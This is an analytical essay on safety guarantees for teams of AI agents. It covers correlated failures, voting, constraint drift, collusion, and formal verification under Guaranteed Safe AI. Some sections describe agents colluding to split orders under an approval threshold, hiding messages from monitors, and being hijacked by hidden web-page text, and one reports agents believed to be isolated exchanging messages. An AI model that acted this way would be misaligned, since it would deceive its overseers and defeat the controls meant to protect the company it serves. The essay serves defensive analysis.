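Bhardwaj and colleagues, who are independent researchers, tested that fifth condition in an August 2026 preprint. They fixed their hypotheses, sample sizes and analysis before running 18,000 missions. In each mission, two agents worked in sequence on a small retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored both agents, so the results don't depend on a model's judgment. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B, and the second used one of three models, each for 6,000 missions.

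| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Share of missions with any failure in which both fail | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | about 780 |
| Ministral 8B, from the same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | about 130 |
| Gemma 3 12B, from another vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | about 110 |

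The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. If the agents failed independently, the ratio would be 1, and two copies of the same model would both have failed on 14.6% of missions instead of 36.3%.

In a handoff, a bad result from the first agent can cause the second to fail, so even very different models would have some overlap in their failures. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found that changing the model reduced the association between the agents' failures both in the handoff and in two other arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work. Only the handoff was part of the registered test.

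Changing the vendor as well as the model made no consistent difference. The researchers had predicted that the association would be weaker for a different model from the same vendor than for the same model, and weaker still for a model from a different vendor. The second part of the prediction failed. The overlap was lower for the same vendor than for a different one, mostly because Ministral 8B is a weaker model and failed alone on 757 missions. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences in skill, and its values for the same vendor and a different vendor were too close to tell apart on the registered test. The experiment used only one model of each kind, so it can't show much about vendors in general. The researchers also disclose that they decided to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the data.

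The 90% figure should not be applied directly to a purchasing team. These small models failed more than a third of the missions, and stronger models may overlap less. Grok 4.5, as the first agent, failed 1.7% of missions and its partner failed 5.9%, with an overlap of 29%. That pair used two different models, and nobody has measured the overlap between two copies of a strong model on these missions. The experiment also measured whether two agents fail the same mission, which differs slightly from whether a reviewer overlooks a buyer's mistake.

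The possible effect is still large. Suppose two agents each fail 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 0.25% of the time. If they overlap as much as the two copies did, and *x* is the chance that both fail, then the chance that at least one fails is 10% − *x*, and

*x* = 0.9 × (10% − *x*)

so *x* is about 4.7%, or 19 times the figure for independent agents. The second agent then catches almost none of the first one's failures.

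Overlapping failures help when a task needs both agents to succeed. The chance that at least one fails is 9.75% for independent agents but 5.3% here. Multiplying reliabilities therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain and overestimates that of a backup. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove both results, so their general advice not to multiply matters mostly for reviewer agents and other backups.

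### Bounds without assumptions

The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, hold however the agents' failures are related. If *m* agents succeed with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, then

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ − (*m* − 1)) ≤ *P*(all succeed) ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ

The group is at the lower bound when failures overlap as little as possible, so that the failure rates add up. It is at the upper bound when failures overlap as much as possible, so that the group fails only when its least reliable member does. Either case is possible, so tightening the bounds requires more information.

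The lower bound guarantees nothing when the failure rates add up to 100% or more, as with four agents that each succeed 75% of the time or twenty that each succeed 95% of the time. The failures could then be spread so that every run includes at least one, and the group would never succeed.

| Event, if each agent fails 5% of the time | Independent failures | 90% overlap between each pair | No assumption |
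|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two agents fail | 0.25% | 4.7% | 0% to 5% |
| At least one of two agents fails | 9.75% | 5.3% | 5% to 10% |
| At least two of three agents fail | 0.7% | 4.7% to 5.3% | 0% to 7.5% |

The first row shows that, without data on joint behaviour, the company can't claim that an agent with a reviewer is any safer than one agent alone.

Measuring how often pairs of agents succeed together narrows the bounds. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three agents each succeed in 60% of runs, and each pair succeeds together in 46.5%. The individual rates alone give a lower bound of zero for all three succeeding together. The pair rates raise it to 33%. Agent 1 succeeds in 60% of runs, and agents 2 and 3 each succeed in 46.5 of those 60 percentage points, so all three must succeed together in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of runs.

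For larger groups, a computer can do the same calculation. It assigns an unknown probability to each of the 2^*m* patterns of success and failure, requires these to match the measured rates, and finds the lowest possible probability that all the agents succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues also allow for sampling error by giving each measured rate a range. They applied this method to four copies of one model on 717 missions, where all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. With data on single agents and pairs, they could guarantee that all four would succeed at least 24.6% of the time. Adding data on groups of three raised this to 41.2%.

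If all four agents have worked on the same missions, however, one can count how often they all succeeded, which here gives a lower bound of about 50%. The calculation is most useful when a company has tested parts of a team together but never the whole team.

Filling in the missing information with a standard statistical model of how failures are related can produce a wrong bound. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two groups of three simulated agents with identical individual and pairwise rates. All three agents succeed together 39.2% of the time in one group and 33.0% in the other. A 95% lower bound from the fitted model was correct in 94% to 96% of simulations for the first group. For the second, it was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 missions and in only 1% with 2,000, because the additional data made the estimate more precise but left it centered on the wrong value.

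### Voting and Byzantine agreement

A company might have three reviewers vote on each order. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. At the 90% overlap, the majority is wrong between 4.7% and 5.3% of the time, so the vote is about as reliable as a single reviewer.

In Byzantine agreement, a stricter way for a group to decide, the members exchange messages to settle on one value, while up to *f* of them may do anything, including telling different members different things. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that this is possible only with at least 3*f* + 1 members. Their result, unlike the theorem about crashed processes and slow messages, assumes that messages arrive within a known time. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) starts from this result.

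A group of three can't tolerate one faulty member. Suppose the reviewer tells buyer A "approve" and tells buyer B "reject". When A asks B what the reviewer said, B truthfully reports "reject". A can't tell whether the reviewer gave two different answers or B is lying, unless the reviewer signs its messages in a way A can check. A fourth member would give A another report, and the majority of the reports would settle the question.

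By this rule, a group of ten can tolerate up to three faulty members, whether or not their faults are independent. But if all ten are copies of one model, and hidden text on a supplier's web page makes that model approve anything, all ten are faulty. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this monoculture collapse. To survive the failure of any one model, a group of 3*f* + 1 members can include at most *f* copies of each model, so it needs at least four different models. Even then, one input might mislead several of them, since different models also often failed together in the experiment.

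Reid and colleagues also warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors and reach a false consensus. A company can reduce this risk by collecting all the votes before any reviewer sees another's.

### Can language models reach agreement?

The theorem shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but a group of language models told to agree may not follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. A run succeeded if all the honest agents ended on the same number, one of them had proposed it at the start, and at least two thirds of the group voted to stop within 50 rounds.

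Only 41.6% of 600 runs with no faulty agents succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. The larger model's success rate also fell, from 75.4% to 59.1%, when its prompt mentioned that malicious agents might be present, even though none were.

Adding one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones reduced success further. The group usually ran out of time and rarely stopped on an invalid result, so these were mostly liveness failures. The malicious agents had to send the same message to everyone, which makes the problem easier than full Byzantine agreement.

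Anand and Pappas ran a similar task with 15 honest agents built on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. The group agreed in 1 of 10 trials with two malicious agents and in 3 of 10 with four, although the theorem allows up to seven. The researchers then added a filter in ordinary software. Before each round, it removes the *f* lowest and *f* highest proposals and passes the rest to the model. With the filter, the group agreed in all 20 trials. The filter also worked when they set *f* to six but included fewer malicious agents, which is useful because a company would know only an upper limit on their number.

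Anand and Pappas point out that their malicious agents pushed towards extreme values, which the filter removes. An attacker that proposed more moderate values might get past it. Newer models would probably do better than the small ones in both experiments. But when every agent is honest, a program could solve the task in one round by picking the lowest proposal, so there is little reason to have language models negotiate. A purchasing team can let its agents make proposals and have ordinary software count the votes.

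### Constraints that get lost

A team can also fail even when every agent keeps its contract. Suppose a manager asks the research agent to compare two suppliers, X and Y, and to keep Y's quote confidential. The research agent sends the buyer a short summary: "Y offers 50,000 dollars, so get X below that." The confidentiality rule was only in the manager's original message, and the buyer tells X about Y's price. The buyer received the product and target price its contract requires, and the handoff satisfies all four conditions for connecting agents.

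Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift, meaning that a safety rule stops governing actions as work moves through a system. A summary may omit the rule, as here, or permission to read a file may turn into permission to change it when one agent delegates to another. Sensitive data may travel through internal messages that nobody checks. Records may be too incomplete to show whether an action was authorised. An agent may also find that it completes more tasks by ignoring the rule.

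Li and colleagues measured part of the problem by replaying 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark of privacy leaks in teams of agents. Forbidden information appeared in the final output in 27.2% of runs and in messages between agents in 68.8%. Filtering the final output reduced leaks there to 2.9% of runs, but 68.8% of runs still had a leak somewhere. Checking every message and memory entry as well reduced that share to 5.7%.

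The replay can't show how agents would have behaved without the information the filter removed, and it didn't test delegation. Checks can also be too strict. In a further test on these runs, one policy removed all the forbidden information but also everything the agents were allowed to report. A better-tuned policy kept all the permitted information and left 1.7% of the forbidden information exposed.

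Li and colleagues propose storing each critical rule as a signed record, with a scope, an expiry date and a version number, so that no agent has to remember it. An agent that delegates a task passes on a limited permission, and a gate checks each critical action against the current rules, whichever agent requests it. The gate would check the buyer's message to X against the confidentiality rule even if the buyer had never seen that rule.

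Li and colleagues sketch a proof that every critical action satisfies the rules in force when it runs. This is essentially the gate theorem with the list of rules included in the state, so it needs similar assumptions, and someone or something still has to judge whether a message reveals Y's quote. Li and colleagues accept that an instruction such as "be careful with this data" may have to stay in ordinary language for a person to interpret.

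### Collusion

Unlike drift, which can happen by accident, collusion means that agents work together against the people they are supposed to serve. Suppose every order above $5,000 needs two quotes. Two buyers want to spend a total of $9,600 at the same supplier, so each places an order for $4,800. Both have kept their contracts, but the company has spent nearly twice the threshold without a second quote. The agents may not have exchanged any messages if both have learned that small orders go through faster.

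A gate can prevent this by applying the threshold to the team's total orders from each supplier. The budget limit already applies to the whole team, so it needs no change.

Collusion is harder to stop when it happens in free text. Li and colleagues cite research on agents that hide messages inside ordinary-looking text and a proposal to look for collusion in records of both messages and actions. Testing each agent separately is unlikely to reveal collusion, because an agent may behave well until it has a willing partner. A buyer and a reviewer that will work together should also be tested together.

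### Limited agents and supervisors

Having several agents can also make a system safer. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that developers should build groups of deliberately limited agents instead of one agent that can do everything. Each would have a narrow job and fixed limits on what it can see and do. For example, an agent that can read both private data and untrusted web pages should not be able to send messages outside the company, because instructions on a hostile page could make it send out the data. Narrow roles should also make it easier to find and replace the responsible agent if something goes wrong.

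This is attractive because software can enforce many of these limits whatever model an agent uses. If only the buyers have permission to pay, a compromised research agent can't pay anyone directly, but it can send the hostile text to a buyer. Together, the two agents then have the combination the design was meant to prevent. Limits on individual agents therefore limit the group only if something, such as a fixed format for product names and prices, also restricts what the agents send each other.

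Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives up some general capability and that collusion remains a problem. They also warn that a coordinator with access to everything would recreate the single powerful agent. Much of their case rests on analogies with firms, markets and living organisms, so it gives more reason to try the approach than to expect any particular gain in safety.

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) uses an economic model in which a designer chooses the number of agents and the rewards that motivate their effort. Ray proves that when conditions such as the level of uncertainty change, the best number of agents changes but the best rewards stay the same. This result still holds when the designer adds a supervising agent, which also needs incentives and can learn more about the team's performance by spending more on monitoring. If agents differ in quality,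 it is efficient to pair the best supervisors with the best workers.

These theorems concern agents that respond to rewards in a particular way, and Ray leaves experiments to later work. The main model also assumes identical agents and considers only economic incentives. It is unclear how well this describes a language model, which receives its rewards mostly during training. The advice on pairing also needs care, because a company that picked the best available model for both jobs would have one copy supervising another, and the supervisor might well miss the errors that matter most.

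## Guarantees relative to a model of the world

A company that can't rely on one language model to supervise another might instead ask for a proof about consequences, such as that no more than $100,000 will leave its bank account. Unlike the budget proof, this proof needs a formal description of the world outside the ledger.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs of this kind for dangerous AI systems in general. Its co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

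### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components.

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs change the world.
- The safety specification defines which of those changes are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the AI's behaviour, or a single output, meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

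For the purchasing team, the world model might describe the ledger, the bank's fees and transfer times. The specification would require that total withdrawals never exceed 100,000 dollars, and the verifier would check each payment order before the bank receives it.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. The guarantee can be a yes-or-no proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound as computing time increases. The estimate is a much weaker guarantee, since it may still be too low when somebody has to act on it.

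The verifier doesn't have to analyse a large neural network. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing library, objects that even a small language model is far too big for verification tools. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a LessWrong post defending the proposal, largely agrees but replies that the guarantees concern the formal world model. The verifier is therefore a kind of gate, but it has to take much more of the world into account.

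Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is a level 1 world model. A causal model that human experts have fully audited is level 3, and a model proved to follow from the laws of physics is level 4. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

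Specifications written as logical formulas with neural networks as their basic terms rank above hand-written rules for a few tractable properties. This ranking is debatable because the formulas still depend on predicates whose truth has to be judged.

### The claim that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, because even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. They believe that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, and they want to build proof checks into hardware. A chip would run only code that carries a proof of compliance, and a drone or a DNA synthesiser would not operate without one.

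One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and spreads it with drones. Under their plan, this attack would fail at every stage. The design software wouldn't produce the virus, data centres wouldn't run uncertified AI, the synthesiser wouldn't make the DNA, and the drones wouldn't take off.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most systems deployed this way won't be neural networks. Instead, AI would discover a useful algorithm, write it as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets its specification. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best, so people would still have to deal with the risks of the machine-learning systems that remained in use. Dalrymple and colleagues mostly avoid this objection, because their framework lets the AI remain a neural network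 that a verifier checks.

### The premises

The argument for Guaranteed Safe AI needs roughly five premises.

1. Testing alone can't show that a powerful AI system is safe enough.
2. People can state precisely which outcomes are acceptable.
3. They can build a world model that omits nothing relevant.
4. They can check an AI's outputs against that model quickly and cheaply enough.
5. Dangerous AI systems will act on the world only through such a check.

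The premise about testing is probably the easiest to accept. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The bridge example supports a weaker conclusion than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Andrew Dickson, a critic whose essay the LessWrong post quotes, points out that engineers' models of structures produce estimates of failure rates, not proofs. The post replies that one can prove a bound on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that some component gets hotter than 15°C. Using models to obtain such bounds is fairly close to ordinary safety engineering. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for much more, including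 an AI that provably never lies.

The specification is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable substitute for "harm" may stop tracking harm once a capable AI optimises for the substitute. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests forbidding clearly unsafe states instead of trying to specify everything people want. It also describes a setup where the verifier only has to show that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety. The cloud computing contract that always reserves enough money for a shutdown uses the same idea.

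The approach could work for a budget or an electricity grid. The post concedes that formally specifying safety seems intractable for conversation in ordinary language, so it doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots. That excludes much of what people now use language models for, including the purchasing team's messages to suppliers.

### Sound over-approximation

Most of the dispute concerns the world model. Dickson argues that any guarantee will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they proved nothing about the physical process of landing. He adds that a useful prediction needs detailed data about the starting conditions, and that these data are often unavailable.

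The reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is a sound over-approximation. Let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the set of outcomes that can really follow if the AI takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the set of outcomes that the model allows. The model is a sound over-approximation if

*R*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *M*(*s*, *a*) for every *s* and *a*

The model then includes every outcome that can really happen, and possibly others. So if every outcome in *M*(*s*, *a*) satisfies the specification, every real outcome does too.

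Suppose a buyer has 60,000 dollars left in the budget and wants to pay a German supplier 50,000 euros tomorrow. A euro costs 1.10 dollars today. The model assumes that this price will move by at most 1% in a day and that the bank will charge a fee of at most 500 dollars.

- The lowest possible cost is 50,000 × 1.089 = 54,450 dollars.
- The highest possible cost is 50,000 × 1.111 + 500 = 56,050 dollars.

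The verifier can approve the payment without predicting the exchange rate or the fee. If the euro costs 1.095 dollars tomorrow and the fee is 200 dollars, the company pays 54,950 dollars, which is inside the range.

The model allows outcomes that cannot happen, so the verifier will sometimes block a harmless payment. If only 55,500 dollars were left, the verifier would have to reject this payment, even though it would cost only 54,950 dollars.

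The range also grows with time. If the euro can move by 1% every day for 30 days, the payment could cost about 74,600 dollars, so a company with 60,000 dollars left couldn't promise to make it in a month's time. Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying one period at a time, and shutting the system down or switching to a safe mode if it fails verification for the next. This suits a controller that runs continuously, but a signed purchase contract still binds the company after the verified period ends.

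If the euro rises by 10% overnight, the payment costs 60,500 dollars before the fee and exceeds the budget. The proof was valid, but the assumption about the exchange rate was false, so the model was not a sound over-approximation.

Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people much like the exchange rate. The model specifies the set of things a person might do, without predicting which, and the verifier checks them all. The budget proof already treats language models this way, since it allows any request. The method fails if the set is too broad. For example, no one can prove a limit on withdrawals if a manager with access to the bank may do anything.

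### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds says this approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He still considers formal verification an important part of a portfolio of approaches.

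He is right that no proof can establish that the model contains every real outcome. That evidence has to come from observation. But moving the difficulty can still help, because "the euro moves by at most 1% a day" is a much easier claim to examine than "our agents will stay within budget". Anyone who looked at past exchange rates would soon find larger moves, and the company could widen the range before relying on it.

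Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to the objection that their approach is unusual in having this weakness, but it doesn't show that anyone can build an adequate model for the most dangerous systems.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as in the scenarios that worry people most, the world must be predictable enough to model. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a sound world model has to cover every plan that might work.

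They also suggest including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. But someone has to estimate ε, and the AI's choices may affect it. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that malicious AIs will very likely find any vulnerability that a proof doesn't exclude. A difference between the model and the world is also a vulnerability, and an AI that searches for profitable actions may end up choosing the ones that the model gets wrong. An estimate of ε from ordinary actions would then be too low.

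The argument about DNA synthesis shows how a hard verification problem can be usefully replaced with a simpler one. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be proposing that synthesisers verify that DNA is safe for humans, and said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that they had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would list safe sequences, and the machine would provably make only those.

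The 2023 paper does describe design software that produces only what is "provably safe for humans", so Hatfield-Dodds had some reason to read it as he did. The list is much more practical because a board, which may make mistakes, handles the biology, and the machine only has to make a comparison that software can do exactly.

The post itself proposes a more ambitious test for viruses. A computer would model each protein of the virus together with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, since over-approximation usually rules out some safe cases. But it is sound only for infection, so it wouldn't exclude DNA that codes for a poison or a virus that kills crops. The post acknowledges that the wider biosecurity system it builds on this test is beyond current abilities.

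### Watching for departures from the model

The post's other safeguard is a runtime monitor, which switches to a more cautious policy if events depart from what the model allows. For the payment in euros, a monitor that reads the exchange rate just before the transfer would detect the 10% rise and hold the payment, but one that reads the bank statement the next morning would detect it too late. Monitoring therefore protects the company only if it detects the departure before the damage is done and a safe fallback exists.

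A commenter whom others call Zac, presumably Hatfield-Dodds, called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about how some advocates use the word "guarantee". But the guarantee holds only if the model of the world is accurate, and a monitor can check part of that while the system runs.

A monitor can only detect what someone thought to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August 2026 that agents believed to be isolated had been exchanging messages in July. This is an example of a channel missing from the model of the world.

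### A bug in someone else's database

A supporter of proof-carrying code proposed a harder test in the online discussion of Dickson's essay. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions. The harder test is to prove that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in some internet server running MySQL 5.1.32, an old version of a common database.

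For the purchasing team, the server might belong to a supplier, and the requests might be a buyer's searches of the supplier's catalogue. The company could try several specifications and models.

- It could forbid all requests to outside servers. A gate can enforce this, but the buyer can no longer search for anything.
- It could forbid every request on a list of known attacks. A gate can enforce this too, but the list can't include a bug that nobody has found.
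- It could include the server's code in the world model and prove that the buyer's requests do no damage. That may be possible for one server whose code the company has. It amounts to verifying how the server handles those requests, and the company would have to repeat the work for every other program that its requests might reach.
- It could use a model in which any request may have any effect on the server. This model is sound however the server works, but the verifier then has to reject every request, because each one might do damage.

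A sound model is therefore always available, since a model can allow everything. It is useful only if it excludes the harm in question, which requires knowing how the other system works. The commenter Zac thinks it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. That is too sweeping, given the euro example, but Zac seems right about unknown software on other people's machines.

A proof that a program resists attack can work from the program and allow every possible input. Proving that the program is no threat to anything else is harder, because it requires a description of everything the program might affect. Omohundro's comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* favours building infrastructure that a powerful AI can't subvert. In this case, the supplier would replace its old server with one that provably withstands any request. The easier proof would then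 be enough, but only the supplier can make this change.

The company's ledger is easy to model because only the gate can change *s* and *r*, so a table of three transitions lists everything that can happen to them. The more a guarantee covers beyond the ledger, the more the world model has to include.

| Guarantee | What the world model has to cover | Can a sound model still allow useful work? |
|---|---|---|
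| The ledger never records more than 100,000 dollars spent | Three transitions | Yes |
| No more than 100,000 dollars leaves the bank account | Fees, exchange rates, direct debits and everyone with access | Yes, if the account holds 100,000 dollars, nobody adds money and the bank allows no overdraft |
| No search by a buyer crashes a supplier's server | The code of every server that the searches reach | Only where someone has verified the server |
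| No message misleads a supplier | How people will understand each message | Nobody has shown how |

A company can sometimes change the world to fit a simple model, as with the bank account. If the account never holds more than 100,000 dollars in total and can't go below zero, fees and exchange rates no longer matter to the guarantee. Omohundro makes a similar point about engineering in general. Chip designers, for instance, follow design rules that make their chips' behaviour predictable, so they don't have to analyse every possible arrangement of transistors.

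### ARIA's change of course

The remaining premises concern how much work checking takes and whether people would use the checks. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but argues that much of the difficulty is in modelling and specification, and that an AI able to do those well may arrive too late. According to the post, AI assistants will suggest parts of a model and look for counterexamples, while human experts will write the model and be able to audit all of it.

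The best evidence on both premises comes from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that demonstrating useful AI under mathematical guarantees would help build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind verifiable "gatekeepers", the programme's name for this kind of check.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview with Dalrymple, explains the first change. The programme had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning its workflow needed. But general AI models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he thought many of the same abilities would soon appear anyway. ARIA therefore cancelled the selection of that team shortly before applications closed and later moved the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple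 favoured a formally verified firewall for the internet connections between critical systems, such as power grids and air traffic control.

ARIA later also dropped a planned round of applications in physical systems, because it said rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". This matters for the premise that dangerous AI will act only through a check, because anyone who can run a model without a gatekeeper may do so. Hatfield-Dodds had raised the related problem that even if developers release AI only as a tool that answers questions, a user can ask it for the best next action, send the answer to a robot, and repeat.

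In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, now led by Nora Ammann with Dalrymple as an adviser, aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends even more on agreement, since they want a global standard under which powerful hardware runs only code that comes with a proof.

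The new thesis also supports part of Dickson's argument about cost. It predicts that AI will produce proofs on a much larger scale, and that people will then mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore funding ways to help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions. It lists runtime monitoring as an additional layer of defence. It leaves open how much AI can help, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is.

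In its current call for proposals, ARIA asks for much less than a model of the world. It wants teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate red team will attack each result. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists £20 million for three to six teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off for proposals. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

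UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying an Ars Technica report, describes a four-week project in which AI agents proved some of the security properties of the Signal messaging protocol, with human review at key stages. The agents could not verify older versions with known flaws, which is some evidence that the specification captured real security requirements. The proofs cover parts of the protocol, not the whole app.

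Commenters on the LessWrong post disagree about whether better software security counts as AI safety. One says that it would be a great improvement but isn't really a safety agenda. Another answers that a laboratory with poor security can't stop a hostile state from stealing a powerful model and using it. Both have a point, because a verified firewall can protect a water system against any attacker its threat model covers, including an AI, but it doesn't restrict what that AI does anywhere else.
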